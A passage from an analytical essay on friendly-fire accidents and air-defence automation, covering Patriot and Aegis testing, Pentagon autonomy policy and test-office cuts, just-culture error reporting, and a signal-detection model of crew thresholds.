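Army testers classified soldiers' performance under supportability, separate from the system's performance. Hawley thought this encouraged them to concentrate on hardware and software and to assess the crew with questionnaires. Soldiers new to a system are poor judges of it because they may not know what they have missed.

When a crew is badly prepared, nobody can tell whether a poor result came from the software or the training. In 2006 the testers often responded by rewriting events to suit what the crew could manage. Congress's auditor had already called this a "hollow test", one that meets the requirement to hold a test but teaches little.

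Even a well-run test reveals little about rare errors. Suppose that 60 friendly aircraft fly past a battery in a test and the crew fires on none of them. At the 95 percent confidence level, the true error rate could still be as high as about one in 20. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 passes without an error.

The figures also apply only to the conditions tested. If the identification equipment works throughout a test, the results don't show how a crew would perform with failing equipment, as the Gettysburg's crew had in 2024. The 2006 Patriot test was useful because the system dropped tracks, matched them wrongly and lost network connections, and simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft followed. If testers had removed those failures from the script, the system would have appeared safer. The Defense Science Board had recommended training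 Patriot crews on confusing scenarios that included surprises, and the same approach would suit tests.

### Patriot and Aegis compared

In November 2024 CSET compared the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis. The two systems offer a similar range of modes, from manual identification to automatic firing, but the services have run them under different policies. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A Navy training manual from 1991 warned them that the identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment might be faulty.

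CSET concluded that the Army had organised itself to favour the system's decisions and the Navy to favour human decisions. It added that neither approach removes the risk, and gave the Vincennes as its example of a crew that failed to trust a system that was correct.

The Navy's record does not fit this contrast well. The crew of the Vincennes both over-trusted and under-trusted their equipment. They disregarded correct altitude data, but they also believed a stray IFF reply and acted on a default label. CSET is also mistaken in saying that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian. The Gettysburg shootdown happened a month after CSET published its comparison, and investigators found too much reliance on the ship's technology.

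The 1991 manual warns that IFF might be faulty and tells crews to get other aircraft to look at the contact. If there is no time for that and no correct IFF reply, crews must assume that the contact is an enemy. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado drew much the same conclusion from a missing reply.

The comparison is still good evidence that policy and training affect how people use a machine. It does not show that the Navy's approach is safer, because CSET had no figures on how often either service's crews overruled their systems. The two services also faced different risks, since heavy coalition air traffic in 2003 gave Patriot crews unusually many chances to make a mistake.

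### The directive on autonomy in weapons

Since November 2012, the Defense Department has had a policy on automated weapons, Directive 3000.09, meant to reduce failures that could lead to unintended engagements. The directive's list of possible causes, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, includes human error, failures in human-machine interaction, degraded communications and software coding errors. All but the coding errors had played a part in the Patriot shootdowns.

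The current version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, show them the system's status, and provide clear procedures for turning functions on and off. Developers must verify the hardware and software and test the system under realistic conditions. After changing the system, they must test it again to confirm that critical safety features still work.

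Weapons that select and engage targets without further human action normally need approval from senior officials as well. The directive does not require this approval for human-supervised defences that protect crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, which describes the automatic modes of Aegis and Patriot. These defences must still meet the interface and testing requirements.

The Gettysburg's unreliable IFF display seems to conflict with the directive, then in force for twelve years, under which operators must be able to see the system's true state. The directive sets a standard, but someone still has to find the violation, pay for the repair and, if necessary, hold back the system. It also requires operators to use these weapons with appropriate care and under the law of war and the rules of engagement, as Garamone (2023) noted in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System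 Directive*.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The office of Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, said the order aimed to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego warned against any revision that shortened testing or limited operators' judgement. The deadline passed in early September, and no new version seems to have appeared by early December.

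A revision could also extend the directive to more software. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, proposed treating software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Depending on the wording, that could bring target-list software such as Maven under the directive's requirements for interfaces and testing.

### Cuts at the Pentagon's test office

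The services test their own weapons, and the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) checks that the tests are adequate. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over weapons that failed in tests or in combat, and its director reports to both the Defense Secretary and Congress. In 2011 the director criticised the Army's Patriot training.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilian positions. He wrote that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions", and he expected to save $300 million a year. Before the cut, the office had 89 positions by the list in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), but a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cites the same audit for a total of 126. By January 2026 the office had grown back to 45 positions. The group that oversees naval weapons went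 from 15 positions to six, then to eight.

The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Staff cuts do not account for the whole drop, because some programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track buying route. The office's staff feared that the services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests. They also told GAO that they now covered weapons outside their expertise, particularly in electronic warfare.

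Hegseth also removed all but one of the office's senior civilian executives. GAO found that these executives had kept the office running through changes of administration and had given it more equal standing with the military leaders of weapons programmes. Without them, the office is more exposed to the turnover that complicated Hawley's work.

GAO acknowledged that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. It found an increased risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings, but no confirmed case. The cuts cannot explain the earlier accidents, since the office had far more staff when Patriot's faults in 2003 and the Aegis faults in 2024 got past it. Faults can therefore get past a fully staffed office, though a smaller one is unlikely to catch more.

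### Who can read the reports

Secrecy also limits learning. The Army classified its Patriot inquiries and the Defense Science Board released only a summary of its review, so engineers working on another system could read Hawley's conclusions but not most of the evidence behind them.

On 30 July 2026 Amy Henninger, the test office's director, restricted 25 years of its unclassified annual reports to readers with a military access card. The official reason, according to the Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), was that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered details into a profile of American weaknesses. Warren replied that hiding reports of malfunctions could lead to service members' deaths.

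The Pentagon's concern is reasonable for some details, since an enemy would like to know when a ship's IFF fails. But the law requires a version without such restrictions, and anyone who saved the old reports still has them. The restriction therefore mainly keeps out new readers, including outside engineers and the families of people killed in accidents.

Publishing findings doesn't ensure that anyone learns from them. The Navy's findings on the Vincennes were public in 1988, but the Army's Patriot reviewers never cited them.

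### The programme manager's case

Late changes are expensive. Hawley cited an American air traffic control system that the government spent more than $3.5 billion on, then abandoned after controllers resisted it and tests cast doubt on its reliability. A manager who inherits a flawed concept may be unable to afford a new one, and training the crew better can then be a sensible choice if the crew gets the training. Smaller repairs can also be expensive, and the Navy's repairs to Aegis cost $55 million.

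Delaying new software also has risks. Holding back Patriot's 2006 software until training caught up would have left crews with the older version and its known faults. Hegseth made a broader version of this argument in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

A Pentagon memorandum on weapons against drones, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, tells officials to treat slow approvals as an operational risk and to give written reasons for any refusal. Interim approval still depends on tests that show a low or manageable risk. This is a reasonable compromise for a base under drone attack, but it makes it harder for a reviewer to refuse approval because crews are not ready.

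Updates can also add faults. CSET described how Boeing introduced software to keep its 737 Max stable but did not explain the change well to pilots. Crashes attributed to complications from that software killed 346 people. The standby arrangement that Patriot's commanders adopted in 2003 was a similar case.

A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 is meant to limit this risk in code written with AI. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, a person must review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. The instruction also directs developers to reuse existing code where they can. Reuse spreads repairs quickly but can spread faults just as widely. Code review also will not show whether a tired crew understands the new screen.

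Releasing software with known shortcomings can be the right decision when the version in use is worse. It then matters whether a named official has the money and authority to fix the remaining problems. The evaluators who reported shortcomings in Patriot's training in 2006 could not even require a plan to fix them.

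## What punishing operators changes

A commander who has no power to rewrite software or lengthen a training course can still reprimand an officer. Punishment is quick, inexpensive and visible to the public. There are four arguments against relying on it. It removes a person but leaves the screens, staffing and training as they were. It discourages colleagues from reporting their own errors. It lets investigators stop before they have examined other causes. It also pushes the next crew towards the opposite error.

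Whether removing a person helps depends on whether the replacement would have made the same mistake. The Patriot crews of 2006 had newer software and knew about the shootdowns of 2003, but they still fired on friendly aircraft in simulations. But removing an officer who failed makes sense if a comparable officer would have done better.

A finding of individual fault can also look like a complete explanation, and the officials who would have to pay for a redesign have a reason to accept it. Iran blamed one person's haste for the loss of Flight 752, and by 2021 it had given no details of any remedy except prosecutions. But punishment does not always end an inquiry. The captain of the USS John S. McCain pleaded guilty to negligence, and a year later the NTSB, which did not answer to the Navy, still criticised his ship's touch screens. The risk of stopping at individual fault is greatest when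 one organisation controls both the inquiry and the discipline.

### Reports before and after legal protection

The evidence that punishment discourages reports comes mostly from civil aviation. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

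In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report incidents, but it could also fine them and suspend their licences. A former director of the later scheme told the pilots' association AOPA, in *Safety through confidentiality*, that the FAA had received no reports after six months. In 1976 the FAA gave the job of collecting reports to NASA, which had no power to punish anyone. The FAA also promised not to discipline people involved in a reported incident, except in cases of crime, accident or recklessness. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) recorded 16,000 reports in less than three years, more than 5,000 a year, when the designers had expected about 2,000 a year.

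Denmark and the Netherlands provide before-and-after figures.

| What changed | Reports before | Reports after |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 1997: the aviation authority had to disclose what reports contained | 1996 level | Half that level in 1998 |
| Netherlands: a criminal case against three controllers over a 1998 incident | Not published | Down 50% |
| Denmark, 2001 law: all reports by air traffic controllers | 15 in the previous year | 980 in the first year |
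| Denmark, 2001 law: controllers' reports of aircraft too close together | 15 in the previous year | 40 to 50 in the first year |
| Denmark, 2001 law: pilots' reports | Not published | Up more than 75% over two years |

The Danish controllers' figures come from the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by an international group of regulators, airlines and unions. The guide wrongly dates the law to 2002; Denmark's own account, in ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System* (2003), puts its start in August 2001. Before the law, controllers seem to have reported only cases in which aircraft came closer together than the rules allow, and few of those. Flying in Denmark is unlikely to have become three times as dangerous in a year, so most of the increase probably reflects events that controllers previously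 didn't report.

Immunity from punishment cannot explain the law's whole effect, because the law also made reports confidential and made it an offence not to file one. The fall in reports in the 1990s helps to isolate the effect of confidentiality. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007) explains that a freedom-of-information law forced the Danish aviation authority to reveal the contents of reports in 1997. The number of reports halved by the following year, and Christensen does not mention any increase in penalties.

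The Dutch case shows that people may stop reporting even when a court imposes no penalty. A Delta Air Lines jet abandoned its take-off at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport when its pilots saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway. The court found that the controllers were not free of blame but did not punish them. Moxon, in Flight International, quoted the head of the Dutch air traffic service as saying "We are still suffering because of it."

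More reports are useful only if somebody acts on them. Danish analysts noticed that private aircraft repeatedly strayed onto runways, and traced the problem mainly to one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. After a safety campaign began in autumn 2002, the annual count rose from 23 to 52 in 2003, then fell to nine by 2006. Weaker reporting could explain some of the fall, but Danish aviation as a whole still produced about 3,700 reports a year.

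These figures come largely from organisations that wanted legal protection for reporters, and none measures lives saved. The Danish and American schemes exclude accidents, so neither would protect a crew that had shot down an airliner, but they do protect reports of near misses and faulty equipment. The Gettysburg's crew had that kind of information in December 2024, when they kept resetting an IFF system without telling the strike group.

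### Why caution only exchanges one error for another

Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed to study radar operators and other observers, shows why a more cautious crew is not necessarily more accurate. The numbers here are illustrative, and real crews fire on far fewer tracks.

Suppose each track has a single score for how threatening it looks to the crew. Harmless tracks score 0 on average and hostile ones score d′ ("d prime"). Both sets of scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. A larger d′ means the display and the crew's skill separate the two groups better. The crew fires when a score exceeds a threshold, λ.

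Write Φ(z) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A harmless track draws fire if its score is above λ, so:

false alarm rate = 1 − Φ(λ)

A hostile track escapes if its score is below λ. Its curve is centred on d′, so the threshold lies λ − d′ from the centre:

miss rate = Φ(λ − d′)

Φ always rises as the number in brackets rises, so if d′ stays the same, raising the threshold λ reduces false alarms and increases misses. Lowering λ does the reverse. Only a larger d′ can reduce both errors.

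| Change | d′ | λ | Harmless tracks fired on | Hostile tracks missed | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 1 | 16% | 16% | 5% |
| Crew more reluctant to fire | 2 | 1.5 | 7% | 31% | 9% |
| Crew quicker to fire | 2 | 0.5 | 31% | 7% | 3% |
| Better display | 3 | 1.5 | 7% | 7% | 12% |

The last column uses an assumed rate of one hostile track in 100, so 10,000 tracks include 100 hostile and 9,900 harmless ones. At the starting point, the crew raises the alarm on 84 hostile tracks and about 1,571 harmless ones. Only 84 of 1,655 alarms, or 5 per cent, are real. Even with the better display, most alarms are false because harmless tracks are much more common.

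The theory also shows where the threshold should be. If a fraction p of tracks is hostile, the expected cost is lowest when

λ = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)]

With one hostile track in 100 and d′ = 2, a threshold of 1 is best only if missing an attack is 99 times as bad as firing on a harmless aircraft. A threshold of 1.5 is best if it is about 36 times as bad. Punishment changes how bad each error is for the officer. A captain who sees a colleague lose his command for waiting has a reason to lower his threshold, and one who sees a colleague punished for firing has a reason to raise it, but neither punishment makes aircraft easier to identify.

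This is roughly what happened between the attack on the Stark in May 1987 and the loss of Iran Air 655 in July 1988. The Stark's crew missed a real threat, and the Navy punished the ship's officers. Commanders then reminded captains that they did not have to wait to be fired on before responding. The large screens on the Vincennes still did not show live altitude. In the model's terms, λ went down and d′ stayed the same, which should produce fewer disasters like the Stark and more like the Vincennes.

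Two accidents cannot prove that punishing the Stark's officers made the Vincennes more likely to fire. American ships had recently challenged several Iranian F-14s without shooting any down, so captains had not become willing to fire at anything that approached. The Vincennes's gun battle with Iranian boats also made an air attack seem more likely, and a crew that expects an attack should need less evidence before firing, even if the Stark's officers had gone unpunished. The threshold for firing can also rise. After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the Air Force barred batteries from firing without permission, and Hawley thought this had taken them out of the fight.

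The best reply to the argument is that discipline can sometimes increase d′. In the laboratory, participants who felt accountable while they could still check the automation did so more often and made fewer errors. An air-warfare adviser who expects to be held accountable for repeating an unchecked report may look at the altitude readout, and so distinguish climbing airliners from diving fighters more reliably. Punishing an officer for skipping a check could therefore improve accuracy, but punishing him because the target turned out to be an airliner gives his successors a reason to hold fire whether or not they have checked.

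### The case for holding individuals responsible

The traditional defence of punishment is deterrence. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers that drafts model laws, argued in 1962 that people who know carelessness can bring a conviction have an additional reason to take care. The legal scholars Robinson and Grall replied in 1983 that a negligent person is unaware of the risk and so arguably cannot be deterred. Their argument is stronger for an operator who misreads a number in the last half-minute than for an officer who knows his equipment is failing and has hours to report it.

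Langhorne Bond, who ran the FAA in 1979, argued that immunity went beyond protecting pilots from self-incrimination and freed them from accountability. He told Congress that the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, but that NASA's reporting scheme had blocked another 116. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. Bond thought that enforcement had lost its deterrent effect, and his regional directors said they had learned nothing significant from the reports.

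Congressman John Burton examined the blocked cases. About 28 per cent had failed because the FAA did not ask NASA in time whether anyone had filed a report, not because of the immunity itself. In another 40 per cent he found deficiencies in the FAA's own equipment or procedures. This supports the view that people whose employer wrote the procedures may be poor judges of who broke them. Bond may still have been right about the remaining cases, nearly a third of the total.

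Under a compromise in force since 1979, a report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) protects only the person who files it, whereas it once protected everyone involved. The FAA can still investigate and record a violation, but it waives the penalty if the person has had no violation in the previous five years and files within ten days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. Reports still rose to 106,087 in 2023. Easier electronic filing probably explains some of the growth, but the scheme clearly survived the loss of its broader immunity, which shows that people will report errors without a guarantee that they will face no consequences.

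Military command provides a reason to hold captains accountable that civil aviation lacks. A captain can change the watch bill, order a drill or refuse to sail with broken equipment, which a junior operator usually cannot do. If the captain never answers for the state of the ship, nobody on board with the power to fix it has a strong reason to do so. The same logic applies to the admiral who put the ship in charge of air defence and to the official who approved its software. Taken seriously, an argument from latent conditions therefore increases the responsibility of senior officers, though in practice they often cite those conditions to excuse themselves along with the crew.

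The law of war also limits leniency. The Geneva Conventions oblige states to prosecute grave breaches such as wilful killing. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be criminally liable for subordinates' war crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. An honest mistake about a target is not wilful killing, but investigators must first establish that the mistake was honest, so a military cannot promise immunity before it knows what happened.

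The Kabul drone strike of August 2021 shows how hard that judgement can be. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, found that the operators had missed at least one child visible on the video two minutes before the launch. According to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021), he told reporters that the child's presence was not obvious even to people who watched the recording later. He called the belief that the car was a threat "not unreasonable" but incorrect. The Pentagon released a fact sheet and kept the report classified, so the victims' relatives could not test that conclusion.

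Relatives are owed a true account of the death, compensation, and an admission of responsibility from someone with the authority to prevent another, as well as a verdict on the operators. Military Times' *No military personnel will be punished for Afghanistan air strike* (2021) reported that more than three months after the Kabul strike, the Pentagon had ruled out punishment but had not finished arranging payments to the families. Reprimanding the drone crew would not have compensated the families. But when an institution punishes nobody, pays late and keeps its reasons secret, the families have little reason to believe that the deaths mattered to it.

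### Where just culture draws the line

Just culture tries to keep both error reports and accountability. In a foreword to the Global Aviation Information Network's guide, Reason wrote that the older idea of a "no-blame" culture did not deal with people who repeatedly and knowingly did dangerous things, and offered no way of telling culpable acts from blameless ones. An organisation therefore has to agree beforehand on where the line between them falls.

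The guide takes its categories from David Marx, who distinguished four kinds of behaviour. Human error is an inadvertent slip or mistake. Negligence is failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. Recklessness is knowingly taking an obvious and unjustified risk. An intentional violation is an act whose result the person foresaw. Marx also compared disciplinary policies. Under an outcome-based policy, the penalty grows with the damage, and under a rule-based policy, it depends on whether the person broke a rule. Just culture uses a risk-based policy, which considers what risk the person knowingly took, so an officer who ignores a warning deserves the same treatment whether the missile hits an airliner or passes behind it.

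Militaries tend to punish errors according to their outcomes, because a command investigation usually begins with a death. A watch team that makes the same error but kills nobody may never be investigated. If punishment depended on the error instead, some officers in notorious accidents would escape it, while others who had harmed nobody would be punished. Victims' families might reasonably object to the first result, and the punished officers to the second.

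Organisations that accept the principle still differ on which conduct they punish. New Zealand's aviation authority sets the threshold at recklessness and deliberately resists what it calls the natural tendency of a regulator to punish negligence. Britain's promises not to prosecute inadvertent breaches that it learns of only through reports, unless they involve gross negligence. Alaska Airlines excludes deliberate disregard of safety from protection, along with any series of errors that demonstrates a general lack of care, and it defines a series as "anything over one". Under that wording, an employee who has already reported one mistake might hesitate to report another.

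Reason and Alan Hobbs added a foresight test that suits military cases. The investigator asks whether the person knowingly did something that an average operator would recognise as making a serious error more likely, such as working while exhausted after a double shift or using equipment known to be substandard. If so, the investigator then applies the substitution test, because the person may have had no better choice. The Gettysburg's earlier watch would have difficulty passing the foresight test, since they knew that the IFF was failing. The watch that took over did not know, so the faulty equipment would not count against them. The American troops at Kunduz were exhausted, but they had expected to leave sooner and could hardly have left on their own.

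Who applies these tests matters as much as their wording. Denmark's Parliament wrote the protection into law and made it a crime for officials to breach a reporter's confidentiality. New Zealand left more to the discretion of its aviation director, so the protection could end when the director left. The authority admitted that it could not fully convince pilots that they were protected while the law still made "carelessness" an offence.

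In the American military, commanders usually decide whether to discipline operators. Said left discipline in the Kabul case to the chain of command. The heads of US Central Command and US Special Operations Command then reviewed his findings and recommended only changes in procedure. Their judgement may have been sound, but their own commands had a stake in the operation. The same conflict of interest can lead to undeserved punishment, since a senior officer who blames a crew may be diverting attention from his own decisions. Peers from outside the unit could apply the substitution test, and a body outside the chain of command could decide who faces discipline. Both could include people who know as much about combat as the commanders do.

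### No discipline and little analysis at Port Shuaiba

The Army's review of the deadliest attack on American troops in the Iran war blamed nobody, yet it produced few lessons, which suggests that blame is not the main obstacle to learning. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone struck a command post at Port Shuaiba, a commercial harbour in Kuwait, killing six soldiers and wounding 35. As in the attack on the Stark, the error was missing a threat rather than firing on the wrong target.

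Soldiers in Kuwait had sheltered in bunkers since 7:00 a.m. At about 9:38 a loudspeaker announced "all clear", and they took off their helmets and other protective gear and returned to work. About 20 minutes later an Iranian drone came through the roof. According to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), an Associated Press report, investigators found that neither radar nor any other defence had detected it. They concluded that "every effort was made" to prevent casualties and praised the soldiers' valour. The parts of their report that reporters could read contain no recommendation of discipline. The report is nearly 400 pages long but includes little about what the Army should do differently.

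The soldiers' sworn statements, which the Army included in the same report, are hard to reconcile with "every effort". Several soldiers said they had asked for equipment to counter drones without getting it, and one recalled being told that this was "not a priority" for the site. The Army had also refused a request for overhead cover because another location needed the materials more. Soldiers saw small drones hovering over the port the night before and had nothing to shoot them down with. The Associated Press reported these accounts in an article carried by WSOC-TV.

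The decision to use the port may have been defensible. Commanders were spreading troops out because Iran might attack the larger bases. Planners believed Iran was unlikely to strike a commercial harbour and oil hub, according to KJLH's *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly Kuwait attack*, an ABC News report. But soldiers told CBS News they had seen intelligence before the war that put the site on an Iranian target list. Anti-drone equipment was limited, and sending it elsewhere could have saved more lives. In that case the Army chose between sites, and a useful review would have explained who made the choice, what they knew, and whether it looked right afterwards. More than 50 pages of the released copy are completely blank, so some of this analysis may have been withheld.

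The inquiry's limited scope helps to explain its result. An official said in The Times of Israel's *US Army probe finds Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait* that investigators had set out to establish facts and circumstances, not wrongdoing, which would have required a different approach. That could have been an advantage, because witnesses tend to speak more freely when they do not fear punishment. These witnesses spoke candidly about refused requests, but the investigators' conclusion did not address their testimony.

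US Army Central opened the investigation and was also one of the two headquarters whose orders had placed the soldiers at the port. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* reported that the command's deputy commander briefed the families in November, five months after the inquiry ended. Several relatives complained of a lack of accountability. Major Stephen Ramsbottom, who was wounded in the attack, has accused two generals by name and asked Congress for an outside investigation. The generals may have good answers, but the public cannot judge that from the review.

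Said's inquiry into the Kabul strike shows that leniency can still come with proposals for change. He too recommended no discipline, but he proposed placing a "red team" beside the people planning an urgent strike to question their conclusions, and better checks for children and other civilians, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon watchdog finds no misconduct in deadly Afghan drone strike* (2021).

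A similar analysis of Port Shuaiba could have started with the "all clear". For a drone that radar cannot detect, d′ is close to zero, because the screen looks the same whether or not the drone is there. However cautious the operators are, they can infer almost nothing about that kind of drone from a clear screen. Punishing whoever announced the "all clear" would not have changed this, and commending the survivors did not change it either. Other bases that use the same radar need to know how far they can trust a clear screen before they send people back to work.
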